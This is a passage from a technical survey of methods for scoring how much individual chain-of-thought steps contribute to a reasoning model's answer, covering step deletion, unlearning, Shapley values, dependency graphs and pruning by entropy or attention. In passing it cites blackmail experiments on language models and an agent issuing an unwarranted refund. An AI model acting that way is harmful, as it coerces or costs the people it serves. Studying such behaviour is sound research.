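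Altering the first step to include an error reduced final accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote only about 170 extra tokens after the altered step, which suggests that it seldom detected the error and started again.

Liao and colleagues made the altered text from the conclusion that the model had written after a successful trace. They removed the sentences that stated the answer outright and put the rest at the beginning. In the faulty version, they changed the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The model therefore started from a nearly complete solution with a wrong result, rather than from an ordinary first step. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong result presented this way can mislead a reasoning model. It doesn't show that errors do more harm in the first position, because they didn't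 insert the same error later in the trace. Aravindan and Kejriwal cite earlier work that found that errors near the end are especially harmful.

### Conflicting results for DeepSeek-R1

Two 2026 studies that deleted single steps report almost opposite results for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Basu and Chakraborty, in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, report that removing a step changed the answer 91% of the time, while Zhai and colleagues found no critical steps.

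| | Basu and Chakraborty | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 32 and 70 billion parameters | The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion |
| Answers included | Correct and incorrect | Correct only |
| Size of a step | One sentence of at least 15 characters | A paragraph or part of one, usually at least 12 words |
| What stayed in view | All the other sentences, copied into a new prompt | All the other steps of the trace |
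| Removals that changed the answer | 91.3% and 92.5% | 0 of 698 |

The models differ, but distillation is unlikely to explain the gap. Zhai and colleagues also tested a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, and only 4.4% of its steps on these problems were critical. The difference in how the text was divided should narrow the gap, since deleting a paragraph normally removes more information than deleting a sentence. Including incorrect answers could raise the rate somewhat, because answers given with low confidence may change after even a minor edit.

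The most likely explanation is how Basu and Chakraborty obtained the new answers. They gave the model the remaining sentences in a fresh prompt and took the last number in its reply as the new answer. A reply that broke off early, or that mentioned another number last, would look like a changed answer. Their tests removed, isolated or shuffled sentences, but never fed back the complete, unaltered text to see how often the answer changed anyway. Without that control, most of the 91% could be cases where the model failed to reproduce its answer or the method misread it.

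Other results in the paper suggest that such failures were common. When the researchers showed the distilled models a single sentence of their reasoning, the models gave their original answer only 6–7% of the time. The paper's prompt template for this test includes the question, so the models should often have been able to solve these easy problems again.

The evidence is even clearer for OpenAI's o4-mini. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, it gave its original label in 1.6% of the single-sentence tests, while guessing would have matched about half the time. If the answers had really changed, the model would have chosen the opposite label almost every time, so it seems more likely that most replies contained no usable label. In another test, on sorting news by topic, Basu and Chakraborty themselves found an error in the program that extracted the answers. Correcting it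 reduced the share of necessary steps for a Claude model from 73% to 3.5%.

Failures of this kind would have made more steps look critical, so they can't explain why Zhai and colleagues found none. But that result is weak evidence that the model didn't use the steps, because the later steps could still state the answer and a capable model could solve the problem from the question alone. It's also unclear which model answered after the deletions. The main procedure uses the reasoning model itself, but the description of the deletion results refers to a judge, the paper's usual term for gpt-4o-mini. On the harder competition problems, 62 of 743 steps (8.3%) were critical for DeepSeek-R1.

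Basu and Chakraborty reject redundancy as an explanation for low scores in other models, but their argument misreads an inequality. They reason that if a trace contains *k* independent routes to the answer, the share of necessary steps is at most 1/*k*. They conclude that GPT-5.4's share of 0.1% on the film reviews would require at least 1,000 routes, which they consider implausible. The inequality actually implies at most 1,000 routes. Two complete routes are enough to bring the share to zero, as *s3* and *s4* nearly do in the pens trace.

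### Unnatural text and repairs

One objection to all these edits is that the model would not have written the edited text. Deleting a sentence can leave a "therefore" without its premise, and changing a number can make an equation plainly false. The answer may then change because the text confuses the model, rather than because the step's contribution is missing. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their measure assumes the model treats the shortened text as a genuine trace. Aravindan and Kejriwal altered GSM8K's own solutions, so even their unedited text did not come from the models they tested. In the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, handwritten sentences had weaker effects than sentences the models had produced themselves.

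The model may still reach the same answer after a step is deleted or altered. If it continues writing from that point, it can correct an altered number or find another method. If the later steps stay in place, it can take the missing result from them. In both cases, the test underestimates how much the step contributed to the original answer.

Avoiding one of these problems can introduce another. Removing the later steps prevents the model from copying the result, and requiring an immediate answer leaves it little room to write out a repair. But this removes the steps that would have used the one under study. Altering the earlier steps, as Zhao and colleagues do, shows whether a redundant step can serve as a backup, but makes the text even less like what the model would write.

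### Suppressing a step inside the model

Researchers can leave the text alone and change how the model processes it. Blocking attention to a step seems the simplest way to do this, though it may not suppress the step very well. Zhao and colleagues tested it on cases in which an altered step they added had changed the model's answer from right to wrong. They set the model's attention to that step to zero in a single layer, one of the successive stages of the model's processing, and checked whether the right answer returned.

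They tried this with three models on three problem sets, and reported the layer that worked best for each of the nine combinations. In seven of them, blocking attention restored the right answer less often than adding random numbers to the model's activations for that step. A direction calculated from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps did better than the random numbers in all nine.

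*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also tried setting attention to zero in one layer, as a faster alternative to deleting units. On grade-school problems, the areas under the perturbation curves were only about a third to a half as large as with deletion. In both experiments, the other layers could still pass on information from the step, so a small effect doesn't show that the model ignored the step.

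### Unlearning a step

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, suppress a step by training the model not to write it. They take the prefix *h* that ends just before the step under study, and ask the original model for a forced answer *a*. They then train a copy of the model to make it less likely to write the next step after *h*. Finally, they compare how confident the original and the copy are in the same answer after the same prefix:

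interventional step credit = |*ℓ*(original) − *ℓ*(copy)|

Here *ℓ* is the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to *a* after reading *h*.

This procedure avoids both objections to edited text. The prefix is exactly what the model wrote, there are no later steps from which to copy the result, and the model doesn't write a new ending in which it could repair the damage. The training takes five small updates for each step. It makes the step less likely and, to limit damage to the model's other abilities, penalises changes in its predictions on another trace.

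In the pens example, the prefix for *s2* contains the question and *s1*. Given this prefix, the original model answers 8 with probability 0.40. Suppose that the copy answers 8 with probability 0.20 after unlearning the line about groups of three. With natural logarithms, the credit for *s2* is |log 0.40 − log 0.20| = 0.69. If unlearning the check in *s4* reduced the probability from 0.98 to 0.97, the credit for *s4* would be 0.01. Leave-one-out deletion gave *s2* no credit because the later steps repeated the result, but the prefix used here excludes those steps.

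Li and colleagues tested the measure by removing growing shares of the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct R1-Distill-Qwen-7B traces and asking the model for the answer. They always hid the step that stated the final answer so the model couldn't copy it. Accuracy generally stayed higher than when they chose steps by how much attention each received or how uncertain the model was while writing it, especially when they removed a large share. The scores therefore help identify removable steps, at least in traces that end correctly. They did not compare the scores with leave-one-out deletion or true-thinking scores, and their test relied on deleting text, which the measure was meant to avoid.

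A second check used one high-scoring and one low-scoring step from each of 100 traces. The original and retrained models each answered several times from the same prefix. The effect of unlearning a step was measured as how often the answers changed, minus how often the original model's answers varied anyway. Unlearning the high-scoring steps changed the answers much more often. This is partly because of how the steps were selected, since a high score already means that unlearning the step changed the model's confidence in its answer.

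The high scores might also have come from general damage to the model. To check, the researchers tested the retrained copies on 25 unrelated problems that the original model had answered correctly every time. Accuracy was similar whether the copy had unlearned a high-scoring or a low-scoring step. This makes general damage unlikely, but doesn't rule out damage to closely related skills. Unlearning "4 × 2 = 8" could make a model worse at the multiplication in this problem without affecting its answers to the unrelated ones.

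Li and colleagues' measure assumes that, after reading the prefix, the model has already formed an internal version of the next step and of the reasoning that will follow, and that its forced answer draws on both. It also assumes that making the step's words less likely suppresses the computation behind them. If the copy only learns to avoid the wording, the step will score too low. Five updates may also suppress a short sentence and a long derivation to different degrees.

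The first assumption may fail early in a long solution. If the model can't yet predict how it will solve the problem, its forced answer may be a guess unrelated to the next step, even when that step later proves essential. The guess may also be wrong, in which case the measure records how much the step affects confidence in an answer that the model will later abandon. As with the true-thinking score, the absolute value doesn't show whether the step raised or lowered that confidence.

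Each step needs its own training run from the original parameters, so a trace of 300 steps takes 300 runs. Li and colleagues scored 1,000 traces for each of two small models, then trained another model to predict which steps would score highly, so they could use the scores in reinforcement learning without repeating the unlearning.

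## Dividing credit among steps that repeat or depend on one another

Leave-one-out deletion gives *s3* and *s4* of the pens trace a score of 0.01 each, although deleting both lowers the probability of a correct forced answer by 0.29. The answer needs one of the two steps, but it doesn't matter which.

Steps that depend on each other cause the opposite error. Suppose the question also asks for some notebooks, and the model calculates in one step that the pens cost 8 euros and in another that the notebooks cost 9. A forced answer is 17 euros with probability 0.90 if both steps are present and 0.10 if either or both are missing. Deleting either step alone lowers the probability by 0.80, so the two scores add up to 1.60, twice the drop from deleting both.

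Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough alone. Suppose two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either would have broken it. Removing either stone alone would not have saved the window, so by this test neither stone broke it. If one stone arrives earlier, most people would say that it broke the window and the other did nothing. Giving all the credit to the earlier step is less convincing for *s3* and *s4*, because the model can draw on both when it answers.

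### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide credit in such cases. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and earn a joint payoff. Here the players are steps, and the payoff *v*(*S*) is the probability of the answer of interest when the trace contains only the steps in the set *S*. With *n* steps, the share of step *i* is

*φ_i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

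The sum runs over every set *S* of steps that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of steps in the set. The Shapley value also equals the average change in probability when step *i* is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the steps to the question one at a time.

It is the only division that satisfies four rules, which Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also use for their own version of it:

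- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole change in the payoff.
- Symmetry: steps that always make the same difference get equal shares.
- Dummy: a step that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each step's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

In the pens trace with *s1* and *s2* kept, the probability of the answer 8 euros is 0.70 with neither of the other steps, 0.98 with either one alone, and 0.99 with both.

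| Order of arrival | Gain from *s3* | Gain from *s4* |
|---|---|---|
| *s3*, then *s4* | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| *s4*, then *s3* | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.145 | 0.145 |

The shares now add up to 0.29. For the notebooks, whichever step is added first contributes nothing and the other contributes 0.80, so each gets 0.40.

Equal shares are a reasonable description of how much each copy of the result contributed, but a poor guide to which steps can be deleted. Deleting every step with a share below 0.10 leaves both copies in place. Raising the cutoff to 0.20 removes both, and the probability falls by 0.29. Keeping exactly one copy requires deleting a step and then scoring the rest again.

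### From two steps to a whole trace

A trace of *n* steps has 2^*n* subsets. The pens trace has 16, a trace of 20 steps has more than a million, and a trace of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, has about 2 × 10^43. Researchers therefore sample some of the possible orders, and each order takes about *n* forced answers.

Repetition makes sampling less accurate. Suppose 20 steps of a trace state the same result. In any order, only the first of them to be added raises the probability of the answer, say by 0.28. Each step's share is 0.28 / 20 = 0.014, but in a single order its measured contribution is either 0.28 or 0. Estimating the share with a standard error of 10% of its size takes about 1,900 orders, or roughly 270,000 forced answers for a trace of 144 sentences.

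In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided sampling error by choosing small cases. They studied written instructions for AI agents, not chains of thought. They divided three sets of instructions into 9, 10 and 11 blocks and ran an agent with every possible subset of the blocks, between 512 and 2,048 subsets per set. Leave-one-out deletion gave many blocks the same score, but their Shapley values differed. Success also fell fastest when the team removed the blocks with the highest Shapley values.

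This test somewhat favours Shapley values because Liu and colleagues measured success as an average over all subsets without the removed blocks, and Shapley values are also averages over subsets. The ties may come partly from the scoring, since each version ran on only three test cases and so could get only four success rates.

In long traces, most subsets also make little sense as text, because a typical subset lacks about half of the steps. With only *s1* and *s3*, the pens trace contains "4 × 2 = 8" but no explanation of the 4. The objection that edited text confuses the model is therefore more serious here than for single deletions. Gaps probably do less harm in instructions than in derivations. Even so, Liu and colleagues warn that removing a middle step from a tightly coupled procedure can make the whole procedure fail. The step then gets a high share of the credit because of its position,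 whether or not it was especially useful.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a method for finding the cause of an agent's harmful action, such as issuing a refund it shouldn't have. The steps in *S* keep their original actions. Instead of deleting the other steps, the method has the model choose their actions again, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of failure.

Shah tested this on a simulated three-step run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The total credit to divide was 0.91, which implies that a redrawn step went wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing just one of the two steps would lower the probability of failure from 1 to 0.30, so scoring them separately would give each 0.70, or 1.40 in all. The correct Shapley value for each is 0.455. Sampling orders gave estimates of 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about zero for the irrelevant one. The test shows that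 the estimator works on a case with a known answer, but it involved no chain of thought. In the pens trace, the model might replace *s2* with a line about the price of one pen, and the original "4 × 2 = 8" would still follow it.

### Shapley values on chains of thought

Leo Gao tried Shapley values on chains of thought in *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. Gao had altered one number in each of GPT-4's correct solutions to grade-school problems and let the model rewrite the rest. The final answer was still correct in 68% of cases, possibly because the model compares several copies of a number and uses the most common value. Changing one copy would then make little difference. Under Shapley values, three equally influential copies each get a third of the credit.

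To limit the cost, Gao blanked out only the numbers in one example solution and calculated how much each contributed to the model's prediction of later numbers. Influence was more spread out in more capable models. The average entropy of the shares of influence was 0.80 nats for the weakest of three OpenAI models, equivalent to 2.2 numbers with equal influence, and 1.13 nats for GPT-4, equivalent to 3.1. However, one example can't establish a trend, and Gao measured effects on the next number, not on the final answer.

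Later studies have mostly divided credit among units other than the steps of a single trace. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues) scores mathematical expressions in few-shot reasoning, where the prompt includes worked examples. Grouping tokens into expressions leaves fewer players to share the credit. *CoMAT* (2024) scores the fixed stages of a prompting procedure by omitting some of them. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) values reasoning steps, but as training data. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) treats whole traces as the players and proves that identical traces get equal Shapley shares, while leave-one-out scores can undervalue them.

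One reader of Gao's post objected that Shapley values assume players can arrive in any order, which doesn't suit a language model. The objection matters most for steps that exist only because of earlier ones. To see the effect on the pens trace, suppose that *s1* never changes the probability and that either *s3* or *s4* alone raises it from 0.40 to 0.98.

| Step | Leave-one-out | Shapley, all orders | Shapley, *s2* always before *s3* | Original order only |
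|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *s2* | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| *s3* | 0.01 | 0.245 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| *s4* | 0.01 | 0.245 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

When all orders count, *s2* gets little credit because *s3* or *s4* usually comes before it. But the model would probably not have written "4 × 2" without first finding the four groups. If only orders with *s2* before *s3* count, the share of *s2* doubles. If every step must come after all the earlier ones, only one order remains and the shares equal the forced-answer gains. All three versions satisfy efficiency because they distribute the full 0.59, so choosing between them requires knowing which steps depended on which others.

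### Drawing a dependency graph

A dependency graph has a node for each step and an arrow from each step to the later ones that use it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) links each step to a minimal set of earlier steps that, together with the question, are enough to derive it. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, a small language model labels every pair of steps (4,950 pairs in a 100-step trace) with a type of dependency, such as inference or repetition, and rates its strength from 0 to 10.

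Jiang and colleagues calculate Shapley values from a graph, without any reruns. Let *x3* be 1 if *s3* is present and 0 if not, and define *x4* the same way for *s4*. If either step alone is enough to support the answer, the answer's support is *x3* + *x4* − *x3x4*. Each step is credited with its own term and half of the joint term, so it gets 1 − ½ = ½. If the answer needs both steps, the support is *x3x4* and each step again gets ½. They apply the method to systems of several cooperating models, not to steps of a trace. In a three-agent system for medical questions, it used 85.7% fewer model calls than rerunning every subset, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the scores from those reruns.

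Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, use a simpler rule for chains of thought, as part of a training method called RECAP. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labels each arrow as support (the later step requires the earlier one), context (the earlier step helps but isn't required) or restatement. The final answer starts with a responsibility of 1 and passes it backward:

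responsibility of step *i* = Σ (*γ_ij* / *W_j*) × responsibility of step *j*

The sum covers all later steps *j* that use step *i*, including the final answer. The coefficient *γ_ij* is highest for support, lower for context and zero for restatement. *W_j* is the sum of the coefficients on all arrows into *j*. Dividing by *W_j* ensures that referring to many earlier steps doesn't create extra credit.

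Suppose Haiku labels *s1* as context for *s2*, *s2* as support for *s3*, and *s3* as support for both the answer and the check in *s4*. No arrow leads from *s4* to the answer, so *s4* gets 0, while *s2* and *s3* get 1 each. *s1* also gets 1 because its arrow is the only one into *s2*, so the division cancels its lower coefficient. If Haiku also added a support arrow from *s4* to the answer, the score for *s4* would rise from 0 to 0.5.

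Every step in an unbroken chain can receive the full amount, so these scores are not shares of a fixed total. RECAP also treats repetition differently from the Shapley value. A pure restatement passes no credit back to the original, and it receives none itself unless a later step uses it. This is more useful than the Shapley value's equal split for training a model not to repeat itself.

Responsibility doesn't depend on whether a step is correct. An early mistake gets a high score if everything afterwards relies on it. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measure how much each step changes the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, a close relative of the forced-answer gain. They combine the two numbers as

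step score = responsibility × *e*^(*α* × *sign* × change in log-probability)

where *α* sets the strength of the adjustment and *sign* is +1 for traces with a positive GRPO advantage and −1 for those with a negative one. They limit extreme changes before using the formula. In a successful trace, helpful steps therefore get more reinforcement, and in a failed one they get a smaller penalty. Rescaling the scores to average about one keeps the overall size of the update roughly the same. The method made a 7-billion-parameter model's traces shorter and more accurate than GRPO did.

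### How reliable the graph is

Nobody has a list of the true dependencies in a trace, so Zhou and colleagues compared Haiku's arrows with the majority labels of three stronger models. The three models' labels matched one another 75–85% of the time, and Haiku's matched the majority on 77.0% of possible arrows. On a score out of 100 that penalises both missing and false arrows, Haiku got 83.0 for support, 51.3 for restatement and 35.4 for context. Its labels are much less reliable for repetition than for logical support, although catching repetition is one of the method's main purposes. The three stronger models could also share mistakes, since all are language models given the same text.

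The graph still improved accuracy by matching credit to the right steps, but the saving in length didn't depend on that match. When the team shuffled the responsibility scores among the steps of each trace before training, average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.1%, and traces became slightly shorter, averaging 340 tokens instead of 352. Using graphs from Qwen3-32B, which agreed with the judges on only 41.9% of arrows, lowered accuracy by 1.2–4.0 points on the four tests.

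Even a perfect graph of this kind would show only what the text appears to use. If a model's answer was fixed before it wrote a valid derivation, the graph would credit steps that had no effect on the answer. The method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* gives better evidence of whether a step had an effect, because its links come from the model's predictions.

### Making steps depend on one another

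Researchers can also change how the model reasons so that its answer has to depend on the written steps. *CASE* (2026) lets the model write its reasoning as usual, then blocks the answer from attending to the original instructions. Information from the instructions can still reach the answer, because the model's activations for the reasoning text already contain some of it.

*Causal Chain of Thought* (Gjoreski, 2026) goes further with a method called CausalCoT, which divides a problem into a graph of small sub-questions. The model answers each sub-question in a separate context that contains only the steps that sub-question directly depends on. In the pens example, the model might calculate a price from "4 groups" and "2 euros per group" without seeing the 12 pens. If someone changed the 4 to 5, the model could not recover the right number from that context, and the answer should become 10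 euros.

Gjoreski reports that answers became more sensitive to changes in intermediate steps, by 12 percentage points on average and up to 21 over the strongest alternative, while accuracy remained competitive. The gain applies to reasoning written under these restrictions, so it doesn't measure how much the steps of an ordinary trace contribute. Steps can also be redundant even when their contexts are separate. If the graph contains two routes to the same result, changing one may leave the answer intact.

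## Scores used to decide which steps to prune

Pruning shortens a trace by removing the steps or tokens with the lowest scores. Researchers usually prune traces in bulk, and most of the measures described so far take too much compute for that. Resampling one trace as in *Thought Anchors* takes an estimated 30 million tokens, so resampling the 130,000 traces in one pruning study would take about 4 trillion. Researchers instead use scores that need only one or a few passes through a model, such as the model's uncertainty or attention.

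Researchers can return a pruned trace to the model that wrote it and ask for the final answer. They can also train a model on pruned traces so that it learns to write short ones.

### Step entropy

*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) scores each step by how uncertain the model was while writing it. It applies the entropy formula to the possible next tokens each time the model writes one, rather than to the possible final answers as Guo did, and adds up the results over the step. This score, called step entropy, therefore measures uncertainty about each next token, whether or not that token affects the answer.

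A related score is surprise, the negative log-likelihood of the token the model wrote, measured here in bits. Suppose that after "12 pens make", the model gives "4" a probability of 0.99 and "5" a probability of 0.01. The entropy is 0.08 bits whichever token it writes, while the surprise is 0.01 bits for "4" and 6.6 bits for "5". A rare slip therefore has high surprise but low entropy, so pruning low-entropy steps could delete the step where the reasoning went wrong.

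Li and colleagues prune a trace as follows:

1. The model writes a full trace, and the researchers split it at blank lines.
2. They calculate the entropy of each step and rank the steps.
3. They replace the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy with a SKIP marker.
4. They give the model the question and the shortened trace, end its thinking phase, and let it write its final reply.

Long steps tend to have higher totals because they contain more tokens, so the paper also defines a version of the score divided by the number of tokens. The paper describes the procedure using the undivided sum, but it isn't clear which version produced the results.

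The researchers chose 80% after a test on 50 mathematics problems with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They removed between 10% and 100% of the steps in three orders. When they removed the lowest-entropy steps first, accuracy stayed level until 80% of the steps were gone. When they removed steps at random, accuracy began to fall at 40%. When they removed the highest-entropy steps first, accuracy fell immediately, and beyond 40% it was lower than with no reasoning.

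This comparison matches the number of steps removed but not the amount of text. The 80% of steps with the lowest entropy held only about 40% of the tokens. A random 40% of steps should also hold about 40% of the tokens, and accuracy began to fall when that many steps were removed at random. The two methods may therefore be able to remove about the same amount of text before accuracy falls. The 20% of steps with the highest entropy held the other 60% of the tokens, so removing the highest-entropy steps first deletes about 60% of the text in the first 20% of steps removed. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence for using entropy to choose which steps to prune than it first appears.

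The next table shows accuracy in percent before and after pruning 80% of the steps.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.5 → 80.8 | 88.2 → 88.2 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 35.7 → 35.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 82.6 → 84.0 | 84.4 → 82.2 | 65.5 → 58.6 | 58.6 → 51.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.5 → 94.4 | 91.4 → 91.1 | 79.3 → 81.5 | 76.9 → 76.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.1 → 93.6 | 92.4 → 91.8 | 79.1 → 74.1 | 66.7 → 65.5 |
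| QwQ-32B with no trace | 93.9 | 88.5 | 62.1 | 56.7 |
| Thinking tokens saved | 1–18% | 27–33% | 36–55% | 37–43% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so each drop of about seven points is a difference of two problems. The most reliable figures come from the 130,000 problems that Li and colleagues used to prepare training data. Pruning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.7% to 62.2% on one part of this collection and from 48.4% to 47.3% on the other.

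The row with no trace shows that some of these tests can reveal little about a pruning method. On GSM8K, QwQ-32B did slightly better with no trace than with a pruned one, so almost any pruning method would have looked safe. On AIME 2024, the full trace added 17 points over no trace, and pruning lost 5 of them. A score of 62% without a trace suggests that the model worked out solutions in its final reply, where it could also have repaired gaps in a pruned trace.

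Li and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write SKIP markers itself. When they rewarded only correct answers and a high share of skipped steps, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.2% to 51.0% and the traces became longer. After they added penalties for using too many markers and for long replies, accuracy was 85.0% and the traces were about a third shorter than the original model's.

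### Predictable steps that the answer needs

Pruning by entropy assumes that predictable steps are dispensable. Li and colleagues support this with a proof that

*I*(step; answer | all other steps) ≤ step entropy

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much this step's wording would reveal about the answer to someone who already knew all the other steps. The bound holds because a step can't reveal more information than there is uncertainty about what it would contain.

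But the bound describes the effect of varying the step, not of deleting it. If a model always writes "4 × 2 = 8" at that point, both sides of the bound are zero even if the model needs that line to answer. A necessary step can likewise have an advantage of zero under resampling.

Entropy does help predict the effect of resampling a step. If the model writes a step with probability *π*, the formula from Du and colleagues implies that the step's advantage can't exceed 1 − *π*. A step that the model writes 99% of the time can therefore raise the chance of success by at most one percentage point. Low entropy is a good sign that the model made no important choice at that step, but it doesn't reliably show that the step can be pruned.

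High entropy doesn't show that a step matters either. In the pens trace, *s1* ("I need the price of 12 pens") could have started in many ways, while *s3* ("4 × 2 = 8") was almost certain. Suppose the entropies of the four steps are 9, 6, 0.3 and 3 bits. Pruning the lowest-entropy half removes *s3* and *s4*, which lowers the probability of a correct forced answer from 0.99 to 0.70, but keeps *s1*, which never changed that probability.

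Li and colleagues extend their proof to sets of steps, for which the limit is the sum of the steps' entropies. This limit quickly becomes uninformative as more steps are removed. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most 10 bits. Removing 60 steps with 2 bits each gives a limit of 120 bits, which doesn't rule out losing all the information about the answer. Dividing a step's entropy by its length removes the guarantee even for a single step, because a long step can have a low average entropy and a large total.

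### Learned saliency

Another way to score text is to train a separate model to recognise which tokens a reader doesn't need. LLMLingua-2, a classifier of this kind, uses the context on both sides of each token to estimate the probability that the token should be kept. TokenSkip, a training method that Xia and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses these estimates to prune a model's correct traces to several lengths. It then trains the model on the pruned traces, with an instruction that states how much to cut.

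LLMLingua-2 has no access to the reasoning model's calculations, so its score measures only how dispensable a word looks. Pruning by this score can greatly reduce accuracy in mathematics. *CtrlCoT* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that TokenSkip shortened a Qwen2.5 model's traces on MATH-500 by 43% but lowered its accuracy from 71.2% to 50.4%. Asking the model to use fewer words shortened the traces by 11%, with accuracy at 71.0%.

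Fan and colleagues attribute the loss partly to missing numbers and operators and partly to the broken sentences that token pruning produces. They retrained LLMLingua-2 on mathematical traces that GPT-4 had pruned, and trained a model to turn the fragments into fluent text. At its shortest setting, their full method used 61% fewer tokens and reached an accuracy of 58.0%. Both figures are better than TokenSkip's, but the accuracy is still 13 points below the original model's.

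### Attention and gradients

Lan, Dai and Li (2026), in *CRISP*, found that while writing its reply, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attended strongly to the marker that ends its thinking phase and only weakly to the reasoning before it. They concluded that the marker collects information from the trace, and used its attention as a score:

score of a step = average over the step's tokens of the attention from the marker, summed over all layers and attention heads

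To test the score, they removed steps and measured how probable the final answer then was under the model. Removing steps with high attention made the answer much less probable, removing steps with low attention had a small effect, and removing random steps had an effect in between. The score is clearly better than chance at this task. However, a step that states the result is likely to receive a lot of attention, and deleting it would make the answer harder to predict even if the answer had been determined long before that step. Attention was also only weakly related to the resampling results in *Thought Anchors*.

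The full method relies on more than attention. The score determines whether Lan and colleagues may keep, rewrite or delete a step, and they merge steps that closely resemble the text before them. Among the permitted options, they choose the one with the highest value of

increase in log-probability of the correct answer − 0.005 × length

The increase in log-probability is a forced-answer gain on a logarithmic scale. The procedure rewrote 57% of steps, merged 18% and kept only 3% unchanged. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then rewrote the whole edited trace with access to the original. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on these traces cut its token use on MATH-500 by 62% and lowered its accuracy from 87.4% to 84.2%. Without the final rewrite, accuracy was 70.6%. Much of the success therefore came from DeepSeek-V3's repairs, so the result provides little evidence of whether attention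 identified the right steps.

Gradients are more closely connected to the answer, because they measure how its probability would respond to a small change inside the model. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pru-CoT*, use them to learn a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for each step. They replace the vector through which the model reads each token with

*w* × (vector of the token) + (1 − *w*) × (vector of a meaningless filler)

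All weights start at 0.5. The researchers leave the model unchanged and adjust the weights together to make the correct solution more probable. Steps whose weights finish below 0.5 become candidates for deletion, and a language model decides which ones to delete. Processing 2,051 traces with the smaller of two models took 1.82 hours on a graphics processor.

Adjusting the weights together takes account of the other steps, but it doesn't give repeated steps equal credit. In an example from the paper, a tennis tournament has *n* players, each eliminated after one loss. Eight steps of the trace make the same argument that there are *n* − 1 matches, and their weights are 0, 1, 0, 0.02, 0, 1, 1 and 0.63. The first step has a weight of 0 even though it contains the central insight that every match eliminates exactly one player. Once some copies have high weights, the others can't improve the prediction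 much, so which copies get credit may be largely accidental.

The weights were still useful for training. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on three groups of competition problems. Its average accuracy was 60.5% after training on the original traces and 65.3% after training on the pruned ones. Pruning by weights alone gave 64.2%, while asking a language model to prune without the weights gave 60.6%. A 1.5-billion-parameter student didn't benefit, scoring 48.8% with the original traces and 48.1% with the pruned ones.

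Students also did worse when a much stronger model made the final choice of deletions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the stronger model deletes steps that it does not need but the student does. A step's usefulness for training therefore depends on the student, and a score calculated for one model may not suit another.

### Two definitions that pick different tokens

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, use the residual stream, the set of activations that each layer of the model reads and adds to. Their method, MIST, combines two scores for each token. If *a* is the correct answer, then

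necessity = log *P*(*a* | question, trace) − log *P*(*a* | question, trace with the token's activations set to zero)

sufficiency = log *P*(*a* | question, with the token's activations inserted) − log *P*(*a* | question)

Calculating the necessity and sufficiency scores exactly takes a separate run for every token. The researchers approximate all the scores at once by multiplying gradients by activations, which takes two backward passes per trace. The top 30% of tokens under the approximate scores matched the top 30% under the exact scores 72% of the time for necessity and 68% for sufficiency.

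On 100 mathematical traces, exact necessity and sufficiency scores were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.07. The top 30% of tokens by one score included 28% of the top tokens by the other, about what chance would produce. Zhao and colleagues see this as a reason to combine the scores, and the combination outperformed either one alone. The low overlap also shows that which tokens count as important depends on the score used, even when both scores come from the same model's activations and concern the same answer.

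They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on traces pruned by several scores. On grade-school problems, accuracy fell by 2.4 points on average with MIST and 4.3 with TokenSkip, while each saved about a fifth of the tokens. Accuracy fell by 11.9 points with a score based on the size of the gradient, 29.2 with surprise, and 35.1 and 45.2 with two attention scores. In a smaller model's traces, MIST kept 75% of the numbers when it deleted half of the tokens, compared with 33% for surprise and 22% for one of the attention scores.

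### Deleting steps or deleting tokens

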